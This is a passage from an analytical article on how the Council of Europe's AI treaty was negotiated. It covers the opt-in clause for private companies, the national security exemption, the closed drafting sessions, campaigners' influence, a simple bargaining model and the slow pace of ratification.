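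Campaigners had more to lose, since the treaty might have been the only binding AI rule for companies in many countries outside the EU. More than 90 organisations and academics joined an open letter, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group. The letter, ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, asked governments "to cover equally the public and private sectors". Companies such as Meta, Microsoft and IBM also had observers, but fewer company representatives attended after July 2023, when the committee released the draft that no longer regulated companies directly. The companies had little reason to argue for a position that several governments were already defending.

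The talks reached a stalemate in January 2024. They were still close to collapse in the final round that March, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*.

Under the final clause, each party must "address risks and impacts" from companies that do not work for public bodies. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these measures can be administrative or even voluntary. Hoxtell calls the result an opt-in and credits the Commission for the declaration requirement. Strictly, the clause has no default, because every party has to choose. But promising "other appropriate measures" is much less embarrassing than announcing an exemption, and Stoyanova finds it hard to say how much the clause's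 two options differ in practice.

### A signature worth more than a vote

A simple example shows how a state without a vote could change the clause it cared about most. Suppose the members value a text that covers all companies at 3 points, and weaker texts at 2, 1 or 0. They gain another 5 points if the United States joins. The United States gains from a treaty among democracies, which Biden's officials saw as useful in their rivalry with China, but loses if the treaty binds its companies. Staying out is worth 0 to it.

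| Rule for companies | US gain from signing | Does the US sign? | Total for the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered in every country | −4 | No | 3 |
| Opt-out | −1 | No | 2 |
| Each state declares its choice | 2 | Yes | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Opt-in | 3 | Yes | 0 + 5 = 5 |

The members do best under the third rule, which gives the United States a vote but does not let it stay away. The 46 members could then outvote it, impose full coverage and collect 8 points, leaving it with −4. The United States gets 2 points if it has no vote but can stay away.

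The threat may have been partly a bluff, especially against an opt-out that the United States could have used on the day it signed. An opt-out would give the members 7 points if the United States signed anyway and 2 if it did not, so they would have to be more than 80% sure that the United States was bluffing to prefer that gamble to a certain 6. A campaign group that valued full coverage at 10 points instead of 3 would have preferred the strict treaty without the United States.

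The staff of the Council of Europe had their own reasons to accommodate Washington. An anonymous source told Euractiv that the Council hoped the United States would fund promotion of the treaty, as it did for the cybercrime convention.

### The national security exemption

The sides were reversed on national security, at least in Hoxtell's account. American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, partly because it would be open to every country. A government that used AI to repress its people, such as China's, would then have had to accept limits on its security services or stay out.

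The Commission could not agree because EU governments, which had insisted on taking national security out of the AI Act, did not authorise it to include national security in the treaty. The United States eventually gave way.

De Capitani's *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, written before the final round, differs from Hoxtell's account by listing the United States among the countries that wanted security and defence left out. Hoxtell's version is probably the better one, because both a civil society representative and a government negotiator supported it in interviews. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* also traces the broad exemption to the Commission's wish to match the AI Act. But American officials may have found it easy to support a strict rule that they expected the EU to refuse.

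The December 2023 draft contained four versions of the national security exemption. Three were limited to "essential" security interests, and one of those required the exempted activities to be necessary. The fourth let each state decide which measures were necessary. The final text exempts activities "related to the protection of" a party's national security interests, without the word "essential". These activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The explanatory report says the treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and covers systems with both security and civilian uses when people use them for civilian purposes.

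Defence was never really open to bargaining, because the Council of Europe's own statute excludes it from the organisation's work.

Each side therefore got its way on its core issue. This looks like issue linkage, but no account describes an explicit exchange, and each concession makes sense without one. Commission negotiators had no authority to give way on security, nor did American negotiators on companies.

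### Who closed the drafting group

Civil society groups attended all the meetings of the expert committee that did the preparatory work between 2019 and 2021, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*. In September 2022 the new committee moved the drafting into a group open only to the EU and states that might join the treaty. The United States therefore attended the drafting sessions, while campaigners and companies were excluded.

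The United States had asked for this to keep countries' positions from becoming public, according to a Euractiv report quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the committee had never formally agreed to the proposal, and that the secretariat, under American pressure, had recorded it in the minutes as a decision.

Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, asked the committee's Swiss chair, Thomas Schneider, to let them join the group or at least observe without speaking. Four member states spoke in favour of closer observation when the committee met in January 2023. Schneider asked the voting members to reconsider the arrangement, and they kept it. Hoxtell reports that the Commission at first preferred an open process but gave way when some EU governments sided with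 the United States and Britain. The arrangement may have been an American idea, but the voting members could have rejected it.

Governments argued that leaks were making negotiation harder and that delegates speak more frankly in private. That is plausible, since a delegate can drop a position more easily if nobody outside knows about it. But secrecy also lets governments avoid explaining what they dropped. Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat for the preparatory papers, including states' positions, and learned that they were not public. As a result, even the evidence for American influence depends on leaks, interviews and a comparison of drafts.

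### Working from the plenary

Campaigners could still comment in the full committee, which met before and after each drafting session. Schneider promised them each new text within days, with reasons for the changes. In practice they had little time to respond, and they often repeated their written comments aloud to make sure delegates noticed them. De Capitani expected them to have less than 24 hours with the last revised text in March 2024.

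Seven groups also published Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023) that January. In July the participating organisations wrote again to object to their exclusion, according to ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). The open letter on companies and security followed in early 2024.

A government negotiator told Hoxtell that campaigners' arguments affected states' positions and the treaty's wording. Hoxtell credits campaigners with three gains. One is the duty on states to assess how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Schneider had proposed such a duty in January 2023, when campaigners were still asking to be let into the negotiations. But that December the whole article was still in square brackets, which marked it as disputed, so campaigners may have helped it survive.

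Another example is the explanatory report's passage on environmental impact, which the EU supported. This was at best a partial success. The December draft had an article on preserving health and, in brackets, the environment, but negotiators removed it early in 2024. The Council of Europe states that the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so a state can give the passage little weight.

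Hoxtell also credits campaigners with the condition that exempted security activities must respect human rights law. All four versions in the December draft already included this condition in some form, and states have to obey human rights law anyway. The condition might still help a lawyer challenging a surveillance programme.

Despite these gains, campaigners failed to keep several individual rights from the early drafts, such as the right to human review of a decision. The final treaty places duties on governments instead.

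### Many signatures, one ratification

The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and Israel signed that day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, by which point all five countries that had threatened to stay away had signed.

However, a state must ratify a treaty, not just sign it, to be bound by its obligations. By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* on the Dutch government database Overheid.nl. Twenty states had signed: fifteen Council of Europe members outside the EU, plus Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Six of the eleven observer states had not signed.

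The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Because the EU joined on behalf of its 27 countries, those three will probably have to come from the other 19 members.

American ratification is highly unlikely under President Trump, according to Hoxtell. Trump withdrew the Biden order that would have helped the United States comply.

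To see how this affected the bargain, suppose that 1 of the example's 5 points for American participation comes from signature and 4 come from ratification. Accepting the weaker clause is then better than full coverage only if the chance of ratification is above one in four. The members could reasonably have hoped for that in March 2024, eight months before the presidential election. Without ratification they have 2 points, one fewer than they would have had from a treaty with full coverage and no American participation.

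This comparison is a little unfair to the negotiators, because a strict treaty might also have attracted few ratifications. None of the 15 non-EU members that signed has ratified even the flexible version, and some would probably have taken even longer if they had first needed to pass new laws for companies.

### Tightening it later

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, approved the draft unanimously in April 2024 but regretted that it treated companies differently, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. The Assembly urged member states to declare that the treaty would apply fully to companies, and expected the treaty to be interpreted more strictly over time (CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*).

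The treaty's text gives this hope some support. Parties can change their declarations at any time, and according to the explanatory report, states that take "other appropriate measures" are expected to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolves. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of its parties can discuss how to interpret it and possibly adopt amendments or additional protocols. States that ratify early will write the conference's rules. If the United States does not ratify, it will not have an equal voice there, and a stricter protocol would face one fewer opponent.

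Norway and the EU chose the stronger option in two of the first three declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. The treaty adds little in the EU for now, because its effect on companies there depends on the AI Act, whose main high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

Critics reply that the concession will stay in the treaty even if the state it was meant for never ratifies. De Capitani warned before the final round that the gamble on American and Canadian participation might fail. The clause has no time limit. The members could have limited the risk by having the easier option expire after a few years, as Intelsat's rules did with the Europeans' power to delay decisions.

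The argument for leniency may also return. Hoxtell notes that strict reporting rules could discourage other countries from ratifying, so the conference may again have to choose between a stronger treaty and one with more members. In the meantime, any state can use the easier option. Ukraine, which was not among the countries reported to have threatened to stay away, has already declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" for its companies.
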